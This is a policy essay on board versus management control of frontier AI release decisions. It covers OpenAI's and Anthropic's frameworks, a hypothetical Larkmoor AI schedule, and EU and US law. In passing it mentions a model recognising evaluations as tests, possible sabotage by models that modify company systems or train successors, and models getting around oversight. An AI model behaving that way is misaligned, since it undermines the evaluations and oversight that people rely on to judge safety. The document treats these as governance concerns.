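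Accounting provides some evidence about how managers use their discretion over what counts as material. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) examines managers' replies to 108 SEC letters asking about the materiality of an error. In about half of the replies, the error had misstated at least one period's earnings by 23.7% or more, compared with a rule of thumb of 5%. Managers usually admitted this. Many argued that the percentage was high because earnings in that period had been unusually low, and the researchers found between 17% and 26% of those arguments suspect. The SEC challenged only about 16% of the replies.

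The SEC tends to ask about difficult errors, so these were not typical. The researchers found limited evidence of deliberate manipulation, which makes the result more troubling for AI companies. Managers who mostly seem to have acted honestly, with auditors checking their work, still explained away errors far above the usual limit. Managers at an AI company work with numbers that depend more on judgment, and they also want to launch a product.

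Managers may also control the people who assess the risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, a team that managers can dissolve is not an independent judge of when those managers must go to the board.

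### Taking the classification out of managers' hands

A company could ask an outsider to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. Delaware's ban on abdication should not prevent this, because the board would then decide how to respond to the outsider's finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes third-party assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices, and recommends that any legal threshold for such audits be easy to update as the technology changes.

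Anthropic has the beginnings of an external review system. Its framework excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, and since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log. But reviewers receive a risk report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so the model may already be in use when they respond. The framework requires external review only for heavily redacted reports on models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. This requirement applies only "if we conclude" that a model has crossed it, so the company still classifies the model first. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases, which is a useful check if the trustees know when to ask.

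An easier solution is to let any one of several people refer a decision to the board. Anthropic already uses this method for redactions, where a report counts as significantly redacted if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that it is. Under a similar rule for releases, a head of safety who was worried about a model could bring it to the board even if the chief executive objected.

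Automatic escalation under uncertainty reverses the burden of proof, so a matter goes to the board unless someone can show that it is not material. OpenAI handled Astra's security similarly. It tightened its controls in early August on preliminary evidence, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited to be sure, work on the model would have continued under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

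Caution of this kind slows development. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI also paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. False alarms will also become more common as models improve. Anthropic said in February that it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk from a given model was low, so under a strict rule its board might have to vote on every new model. A company can reduce this burden by letting one board decision cover a class of similar models until their abilities or safeguards change.

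Directors can also check the classifications afterwards. Managers would list the decisions they placed just below the line, and an outside reviewer would re-examine a sample. If the reviewer thought that six out of ten belonged above the line, the directors would know that the threshold was not working. Anthropic's board already gets something comparable, a quarterly update on reports that staff may have broken the framework, "whether substantiated or not". These checks matter because formal compliance can hide unwelcome cases. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

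### An example schedule

The schedule below is an example for an imaginary Delaware company, Larkmoor AI. Larkmoor has a board of nine and a safety committee of three directors who do not work for the company.

| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights, unless the model is clearly below every capability threshold | Full board | Nobody can recall the copies |
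| Weakening the safety framework | Full board | The lower standard applies to every later model |
| First public release of a model that may have crossed a threshold | Full board | The danger is new, and users keep what they learn |
| A training run larger than any the directors have approved | Safety committee | The company can stop the run, but the model may gain unexpected abilities |
| Testing dangerous abilities with the safeguards off | Safety committee | Harm could spread outside within minutes, but tests are too frequent for the full board, so the committee approves conditions for a series |
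| Letting a model change the company's own systems or train its successor | Safety committee | Sabotage could be hard to notice and could affect later models |
| Public release of a model clearly below every threshold, with unchanged safeguards | Management | Such releases are frequent, and the company can withdraw the model |
| Stopping or restricting a model | Management | Delay is the main danger; the committee approves any restart |

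Four rules go with it:

- If the safety team cannot show that a model is below a threshold, everyone treats it as above.
- The team compares each model with the last one that the directors examined.
- The head of safety, any director or the outside reviewer can send a decision up a level, and no manager can send it back down.
- If the directors cannot meet in time, the more cautious option applies until they do.

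Suppose Larkmoor wants to offer a new model on its own servers. The model scores just below the threshold for help with biological weapons, but its written reasoning suggests that it recognised a third of the tests as tests. The chief executive calls this a routine release. The head of safety disagrees, because the tests no longer show that the model is below the threshold, and sends the decision to the full board. The directors may still approve the release. If users find a way around the model's filters three weeks later, the manager on duty can restrict the model within minutes, and the committee decides when to restore it.

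The words "clearly" and "may have" in the example leave room for argument. A chief executive who controls the head of safety's job can also discourage objections, so Larkmoor's directors might require the committee's consent before anyone dismisses the head of safety. The directors could also repeal the whole page by resolution, so they might put the first row in the charter.

### The case against reserving too much

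The full board could not keep up if every dangerous decision went to it, though that rule would be simpler. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic released one model on 22 September 2026 and another on 28 September, with a third due soon afterwards. A board that voted on each would have held three meetings in quick succession, half as many as the median S&P 500 board holds in a year. Directors who vote that often on technical papers will probably start approving whatever they receive. Managers could then answer any criticism by citing the board's approval, even though the directors had added no judgement of their own.

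Rigid triggers can also divert effort from better uses. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's framework welcomed the end of some old requirements that had been "distorting our safety efforts". GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, though it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The same worry applies to OpenAI, which is rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approach or cross the framework's thresholds. Some revision is sensible because much of that document dates from 2023, but a threshold has little value if managers can move it when a model approaches it.

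A long list also has a legal disadvantage, because managers may read it as complete and assume they can decide anything it omits. They would then be less likely to bring an unforeseen danger to the directors than under a short list with a general clause for other grave risks.

These objections are strong against a board vote on every release but much weaker against a vote on the rare decisions in Larkmoor's first three rows. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and first designated a model, Astra, as Critical in September 2026. A rule that sent only the first release at that level to the full board would have required one vote in almost three years.

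## Who decides at the frontier AI companies

The leading AI developers leave more decisions to managers than the imaginary Larkmoor does. None of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (now part of SpaceX) has published rules that clearly require directors to vote before the first release of a model that may have crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI comes closest, because a committee of directors can stop a release. Anthropic requires its board's approval for one class of release.

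### How a release moves through OpenAI

An appendix to OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework states that "OpenAI Leadership" makes "all final decisions", including whether to release a new model and how much of the risk that remains after safeguards to accept. It defines OpenAI Leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Before the decision, staff test the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the planned protections and the remaining risk. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of staff that judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI Leadership.

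The advisory group has little independence. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who can decide for the whole group. Leadership can also act without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

Directors are involved last, through the board's Safety and Security Committee, which receives "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports from leadership. The board may reverse a decision "where necessary", but this power adds little, since a Delaware board can normally overrule its chief executive anyway. The framework sets no deadline for the committee's review, so the committee could comply by reviewing a release after it happened.

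OpenAI's leadership controls the standards as well as the releases. A proposed change to the framework goes to the advisory group and then follows the usual route, which ends with the chief executive or a designee. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The framework does not require a board vote for this, although under Anthropic's policy this kind of decision goes to the board.

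OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, refers to the same appendix for who approves a deployment. The company's lawyers oversee changes to the newer framework. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. They also go to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which supervises these risks under European Union rules.

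These two documents leave OpenAI's directors responsible for releases but reserve no decisions for them. Other texts also give the committee powers, and some grant more than these two do.

### The committee from 2024 to the restructuring

The Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory body to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors leading it.

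In September 2024, Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, managers would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee would, "along with the full board", oversee launches and have the authority to delay one until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. That wording leaves it unclear whether the committee could delay a launch by itself or needed the other directors to agree.

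A corporate restructuring forced OpenAI to be more exact about who decides. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned a conversion that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control a new public benefit corporation that runs the business. In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

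The fullest public text is the memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). Its main terms on safety decisions are these:

- The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the public benefit corporation.
- The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
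- A contract between the Foundation and the corporation will give the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions relating to safety and security.
- The chair may attend all meetings of the corporation's board and its committees, and receives the information that its directors receive.
- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.

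The second term partly makes up for management's control of the framework. If managers set a threshold too high, or move it, the committee can still halt a model that passes.

The mission-only rule is much stricter than the balancing duty that directors of a public benefit corporation normally have. The rule is in the corporation's charter, so managers cannot repeal it. However, the memorandum applies it to the corporation's board and to members of the committee, and does not mention officers. An officer decides on releases under the Preparedness Framework. The rule therefore plainly covers a release only when directors take part in the decision, though one could argue that officers must follow it too, since their authority comes from the board.

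The memorandum also contains a real list of reserved decisions. As long as the Foundation holds a special class of the corporation's stock, the corporation needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change its stated mission;
- sell itself or its material assets;
- issue more of the special stock;
- create most kinds of new stock that can vote on directors;
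- amend its charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the holder of the special stock.

These decisions concern the company's legal form and ownership, like those that Delaware's statute reserves. They do not include whether to release a dangerous model, so the committee's power over releases comes from the separate contract.

The contract lets a committee of one company control the products of another. Delaware law forbids a corporation's board to give away its authority, but a challenge to the contract on that ground would probably fail. The Foundation is a stockholder of the corporation, and section 122(18), which the memorandum does not cite, allows a company to promise a stockholder that it will act only with the consent of a named body.

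### Whether the committee has the final say

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive makes the final decision on releases, the committee can review it, and the board may reverse it. Press reports have instead credited the committee with the final say. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, based on an Associated Press interview from November 2025, describes a four-person panel with authority to halt a release it finds unsafe.

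The press is right about the power to stop a release. The memorandum is later and more specific than the framework, and it lets the committee halt a release without a vote of the full board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by two advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025. The framework therefore still treats OpenAI as one company with one board. OpenAI could correct this in the rewrite that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August.

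The framework is the better guide to who decides to go ahead with a release, because the public texts do not transfer that decision from the chief executive to the committee. The power to halt a release is a veto, so a release can go ahead if nobody uses it.

The "effective approval right" could change that answer, depending on what it means. It may mean that no significant release can go ahead until the committee approves it, which would make release a reserved decision. Or it may mean that the corporation can release a model unless the committee objects. The word "approval" favours the first reading, while "effective" gives some support to the second. The memorandum's statement that the right is "consistent with current practice" also supports the second, because OpenAI had described its practice before the restructuring as oversight with authority to delay.

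Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion, fits the first reading slightly better. Not For Private Gain quotes him as telling the court in May 2026 that the committee had often asked for more data "prior to final review", and that this had delayed models. So some models seem to reach the committee routinely before release, but only the contract could settle whether this is required. By September 2026, OpenAI had published neither the contract nor the board's written consent of 15 September 2024, which defines the committee's authority. OpenAI must give the California attorney general a copy of the contract and of any material amendment.

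The difference between requiring the committee's approval and giving it only a veto matters when the committee has not acted. Suppose the advisory group recommends a release on a Thursday, the chief executive approves it that day, and the committee does not meet until the following week. If the committee has to approve releases, the company must wait for it. If the committee has only a veto, the company can release the model on Friday, so the members have to notice the danger, convene and object within a day. After a release, the committee could still have the model taken off OpenAI's own servers, but it could not recall published weights.

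Members are also easier to hold accountable when they must approve each release than when they can only veto it. Those who must approve a release have to form a view on it and cannot later say that nobody asked them. If members with a veto stay silent, nobody can tell whether they examined the model and found it acceptable or never looked at it.

The committee does not have the final say within the Foundation either, because the Foundation's board, on which Altman sits, can normally change the committee's membership and authority. OpenAI has to give the California attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent. Abolishing the halting power would probably breach the memorandum, in which OpenAI agreed that the committee "will continue to have" it. Reassigning a committee member who objects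 too often would be much harder to challenge.

### How the committee has used its powers

Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. At the trial, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" and that managers had not resisted. This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. It doesn't show what would happen in a serious dispute, because managers seem to have agreed each time. Neither the models nor the reasons for the delays are public.

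The committee's part in the most important release decision so far is unclear. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, it also announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. The announcement describes the tests, the new protections and the plan to let a small group of testers use the most advanced abilities first, but it does not mention the board or the committee. The committee may well have reviewed Astra in private, though outsiders cannot tell whether any director voted on it.

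Managers also hold models back themselves. Later that month OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised. The Preparedness Framework is meant to work this way, and the decision is reassuring about the managers who made it. But it is little evidence of what directors would do if managers wanted to go ahead with a release.

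OpenAI's most recent account of its process, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), is vague about the committee's role. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before the model moves from internal use to the public. The company's determinations at these stages "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen" by the committee. This extends the committee's oversight to internal deployment, which a rule about public releases would miss. But the word "may" leaves the oversight optional, and a reserved decision would have to be mandatory.

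A committee also needs time and help to use a veto well. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them supervise the corporation, though it had hired people to make grants. Under the memorandum, the corporation must provide, free of charge, the staff and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore demand a technical staff for the committee. Staff borrowed from the corporation would know the models well, but they would be reviewing their own colleagues' work.

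Most directors sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation, so the people who supervise the corporation are largely the people who run it. In November 2025, Kolter was the only one of the committee's four members who was not also a director of the corporation. OpenAI had promised California that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board. By the time Not For Private Gain published its review, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had added two directors and given each a seat on both boards.

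The OpenAI Foundation then announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. He will attend meetings of the corporation's board as a non-voting observer, so his appointment appears to meet the promise. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

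Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second member who does not sit on the corporation's board, and he can question the safety team's technical work in detail. It does not change the committee's powers. If the other members stayed on, directors who sit on both boards would still hold three of the committee's five votes.

### Anthropic's board and its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's managers also make the release decision, but its board plays a different role. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the decision to both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the officer could presumably hold up a release by refusing to agree, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do.

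For most releases, Anthropic's directors are in a weaker position on paper than OpenAI's committee. They receive the risk assessment only after the two executives have accepted it, and the policy does not expressly give them the power to halt a release, as OpenAI's committee has. They do not strictly need an express power, because Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with a single board above its managers, and that board can order the chief executive to stop. But directors are less likely to use a general power with no procedure attached than one that is written down and assigned to a committee.

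Anthropic's rule is stronger in one situation, when a release depends largely on marginal risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then give their approval, which makes this a reserved decision, and silence from the directors would block the release. Requiring approval here is sensible, because managers under commercial pressure will be tempted to point to the dangers of rivals' models. OpenAI's framework allows a similar argument without requiring a board vote.

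The rule does not cover releases that the executives justify without citing rivals. Suppose a model could help a skilled biologist make a weapon, and the two executives conclude that the company's filters reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Their argument does not depend on what rivals have done, so the board need not approve the release, however bad the consequences would be if the filters failed. Executives who want to avoid a vote therefore have a reason to claim that their safeguards are sufficient rather than that everyone else's are worse. The rule may discourage weak excuses, but the amount of harm a release could do doesn't determine whether the board votes on it.

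Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on who approves changes to their policies. Under version 2.2, in force for much of 2025, Anthropic's board had to approve any change after consulting the Trust. OpenAI's framework leaves changes to the chief executive or a designee. Board approval did not prevent Anthropic from dropping older commitments in the 2026 rewrite, but it means directors have to take responsibility for a weaker standard.

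In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its board has a safety and risk committee. The name does not show whether the committee can block anything, because the board could give such a committee its full authority over releases or ask it only to read reports and advise. OpenAI's committee kept the same name while it went, within four months, from advising the board, with the chief executive as a member, to being able to delay a launch.

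For catastrophic risk, the most important term in the new committee's charter would be a requirement that managers get its consent before taking a step they could not reverse. Without such a term, the committee might keep directors better informed, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still decide on releases under the policy. A committee that included the chief executive would also be a poor check on decisions the chief executive had already made.

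### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four companies published frameworks in 2025 that gave their boards little or no part in individual releases.

Google DeepMind's framework allowed a model that had reached a dangerous capability level to go on general release only after an appropriate "corporate governance" body had accepted its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The examples of governance bodies in the February 2025 version were internal councils at Google and Google DeepMind, whose members are managers and staff, though the term might suggest a board of directors. The framework did not require approval from the board of the parent company, Alphabet, whose directors have legal authority over the business.

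Meta's framework, also from February 2025, gave the decision to a "leadership team". After staff had assessed the remaining risk, this team could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, so the team's decisions included whether to release weights, which a company cannot recall once they are published. The framework left that choice to managers, as it did for releases on Meta's own servers.

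Microsoft's February 2025 framework named the decision-makers more exactly. The executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, made the final decision on deploying a model with dangerous abilities. They had to consider whether the model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk. A committee of Microsoft's board oversees its responsible AI policies in general, which is the usual form of retained responsibility.

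xAI's 2025 framework provided for "risk owners" on its staff, each responsible for a particular danger such as weapons or loss of control. It did not make clear who would approve a release. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so the directors at the top of the company now also oversee a rocket and satellite business. The same is true in kind of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, whose boards have large businesses other than frontier AI to supervise. A release that would dominate a meeting at Anthropic could be one item among many at these companies.

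In the table, the entries for these four companies describe their 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who can stop or reverse it | What goes to directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designee, advised by a staff group | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, by an express power | Briefings on safety tests for major releases, and reports that the committee asks for; material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, for oversight |
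| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, under its general powers; it and the Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | The risk assessment, after the executives approve it; quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | Alphabet's board, under its general powers | No vote on individual releases |
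| Meta | A leadership team | The board, under its general powers | No vote on individual releases |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | The board, under its general powers | General oversight of responsible AI by a board committee |
| xAI | Not clearly stated | The board of its parent, SpaceX, under its general powers | No vote on individual releases |

The third column could be falsely reassuring, because a board can overrule managers in time only if it hears of the decision beforehand. Only the first two companies' published rules describe in any detail what information directors receive.

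### What SaferAI's study measured

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, supported each score with quotations, and suggested improvements. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

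The scores for board-level oversight were unusually far apart. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, received 90%. Anthropic, which had the best framework overall, received 25%, and the other nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, received 10% or less. On a related criterion, having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, Anthropic scored 75% because of its Responsible Scaling Officer, while the median company scored zero.

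OpenAI's 90% score is high for a company whose framework leaves every final decision to the chief executive. One reason is that the researchers scored whether a framework contains a commitment, which they acknowledge does not measure the commitment's quality. A named board committee that can review decisions and demand reports counts as strong oversight, even if it never has to approve anything. For the question of which decisions stay with the board, the score is best read as evidence that OpenAI had a board-level structure on paper when most of its competitors did not.

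The researchers also caution that companies may not follow their own frameworks, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. A company's score may therefore not reflect how closely its directors question releases or whether its committee ever objects. Kolter's testimony about two requested delays provides a little evidence of practice that a study of published frameworks could not have captured.

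Some of the board-level scores are also out of date. The study came before the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which introduced the approval rule for marginal risk, and before Anthropic disclosed its safety and risk committee. Anthropic's score of 25% therefore does not measure its current arrangements. OpenAI's score depended on a framework that the company has since begun to rewrite.

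Two of the study's broader findings are likely to outlast the individual scores. First, many frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto, a problem that remains in OpenAI's documents even after an agreement with two attorneys general. Second, the typical company fell furthest short of what its competitors had already promised on governance. The median governance score was 20%, while a company that copied the best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this gap may exist because companies can borrow governance from other industries, while the science of measuring AI risk is still developing. If so, technical difficulty doesn't excuse the lowest-scoring companies, since a company can adopt a written rule that directors must approve the publication of a model's weights without having a better test for biological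 weapons knowledge.

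## Laws and codes that give AI risk to the board

Legislators could require directors to vote on a dangerous release, a rule that most AI companies have not adopted for themselves. By early December 2026, none of the main AI laws or codes in the European Union or the United States contained this requirement. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because it calls for a committee of directors, or some other independent body, to oversee the gravest risks. The California and New York laws mostly require a company to describe how it governs itself. The leading bills in Congress would give the government the power to block a release.

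### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. Article 55 requires these companies to test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article does not mention directors. The detail is in a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act.

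Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on systemic risk, divides the work into four responsibilities. A company is presumed to have complied if it allocates them as follows, in a way that suits the risks of its models.

| Responsibility | Who holds it in a large company | Lighter rule for small and mid-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company assesses and reduces the risk | A committee of directors, or one or more other independent bodies | One director may hold it |
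| Ownership: managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | Executives who also run the risky work, such as the head of research | None |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | One executive, with no express ban on also running research |
| Assurance that the processes are adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate | The directors periodically assess the processes themselves |

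The code's term for the directors in this table is "the management body in its supervisory function". A management body is the body that national law empowers both to run a company and to supervise its managers. Germany splits these jobs between two boards, but a Delaware company has only one, so the term most naturally means its directors when they supervise managers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee broadly fits the description, although it belongs to the Foundation.

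Measure 8.1 does not require such a committee to approve a release. The committee oversees the company's processes, while executives manage the risk itself. Under Measure 4.2, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold the model back, restrict it or recall it as necessary. But the measure does not specify who decides whether the risks are acceptable. The company only has to describe, in a report to the Commission's AI Office, how it decided to go ahead. OpenAI's chief executive could therefore make every release decision without departing from the code.

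It makes sense for the heads of research and products to be responsible for the risk, because they create it and can do the most to reduce it. The separate executive for support and monitoring acts as a check on them. But all of them are managers, and the code does not require them to take a disagreement about a release to the board.

A company can even qualify for the presumption by assigning the oversight role to a "suitable independent body", such as a council, instead of its directors. The chapter defines independence for outside evaluators but not for these bodies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could reasonably claim to qualify, but Google DeepMind's internal councils of managers and staff would have a weak case. A company might also rely on the board of a European subsidiary, as OpenAI already gives its Irish board a part in supervising these risks. A subsidiary's directors can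 ask questions, but they normally have no authority over the parent company's chief executive.

Measure 8.2, which offers no such alternative, requires the "management bodies" to oversee whether the people with these four responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Directors who had never asked whether the safety team had enough computing power to test a new model would struggle to show that they had provided this oversight.

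Measure 8.1 mentions approval by directors only in its rule for small companies, whose directors might approve the periodic assessment of the company's safety framework. A large company's framework takes effect once it has "received required approvals" under whatever procedure the company has chosen.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it has to show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

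The AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, that is up to $1.5 billion. The company pays the fine, not its directors. The code is voluntary, so ignoring Measure 8.1 is not an offence in itself, but the company would lose the presumption and have to persuade the AI Office that it satisfied article 55 by other means.

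### California and New York

California's SB 53 has a narrower aim than the EU code. It is meant to make large developers publish their safety frameworks and follow them. The framework must describe how the company institutes "internal governance practices" to ensure that it carries out its safety processes. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it must also cover catastrophic risk from the company's own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. The law therefore covers internal deployment, but it lets the company choose who makes the decisions. A framework under which the chief executive alone decides on every release would be lawful if it described that arrangement accurately.

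SB 53 makes the framework binding, so it can give legal force to a decision reserved for the board, but only if the company has chosen to reserve it. If a framework requires a full board vote before anyone publishes the weights of a model past a capability threshold, a manager who skipped the vote would put the company in breach of the law.

It also gives companies a reason not to reserve any decisions for the board. If a company's framework promises a board vote, the company can be penalized when a manager forgets to arrange it. Lawyers who draft the framework with penalties in mind will prefer to say that the board "may review" a release, because that wording is almost impossible to breach.

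A company can also drop a promise fairly easily. It has 30 days after making a "material modification" to its framework to publish the change and a justification. Managers could therefore remove the board vote, publish the weights the next day, and disclose and justify the change three weeks later. DLA Piper notes that the law does not define "material modification", though removing a board vote on irreversible releases would surely count as one.

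SB 53's whistleblower rules require a large developer to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law also requires the company to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It doesn't require the company to send these summaries to the board, so state officials may receive regular accounts of a risk that the directors have never discussed.

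The state's attorney general enforces the civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 1.25% of the $80 million that the hypothetical release of model weights would have earned. A penalty of that size is unlikely to change a chief executive's mind. Directors who knowingly let the company break the law have more to fear from an oversight claim.

New York's RAISE Act will add little to the board's role when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law follows California's closely, including on internal governance and internal use. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The bill that the legislature first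 passed went further. It would have required companies to put senior staff in charge of compliance and prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it didn't assign any decisions to directors either.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to enact such a law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees signs of a consensus, in the states and abroad, on making companies implement and publish safety frameworks. This approach suits a field where nobody is sure which safeguards are right. That uncertainty is a weaker reason to leave governance unspecified, because a legislature can require directors to vote on publishing a model's weights without knowing how to measure biological risk.

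### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious federal proposals as of early December 2026, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison mentions no duties for directors in any of the bills.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version introduced in July, would leave the most to companies. A developer's framework would have to cover its internal governance and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Each year, an independent auditor would have to examine whether the company has given "senior personnel", who are managers, the power to implement the framework. The bill's rules on frameworks, audits and outside assessments do not mention a board.

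The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor to judge their safeguards and governance at least every six months. The assessor would send its report to the government and "the developer" at the same time. A general counsel could receive the report for the developer, respond within the 14 days that the bill allows, and never show it to a director. The bill could easily have required the assessor to address the report to the board.

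If a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend its development, release or internal use by emergency order. This would work for a model on the company's own servers but badly for published weights, because the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people acting with them, not a stranger who had already downloaded the file. The bill treats the release of weights as a "substantial modification" that requires a public report, but the company could publish the report and the weights together, so the Secretary might have no time to act.

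Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Hashim and colleagues say it would still set no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would deal better with irreversible releases, because a company would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or public use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A federal agency could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, giving the government control over some training decisions. Most of the draft's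 provisions would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once.

A government veto has a clear advantage over a board vote because officials do not profit from the release. They also answer to the public, which would bear most of the harm. If only one of these checks were possible, the government veto would protect the public better.

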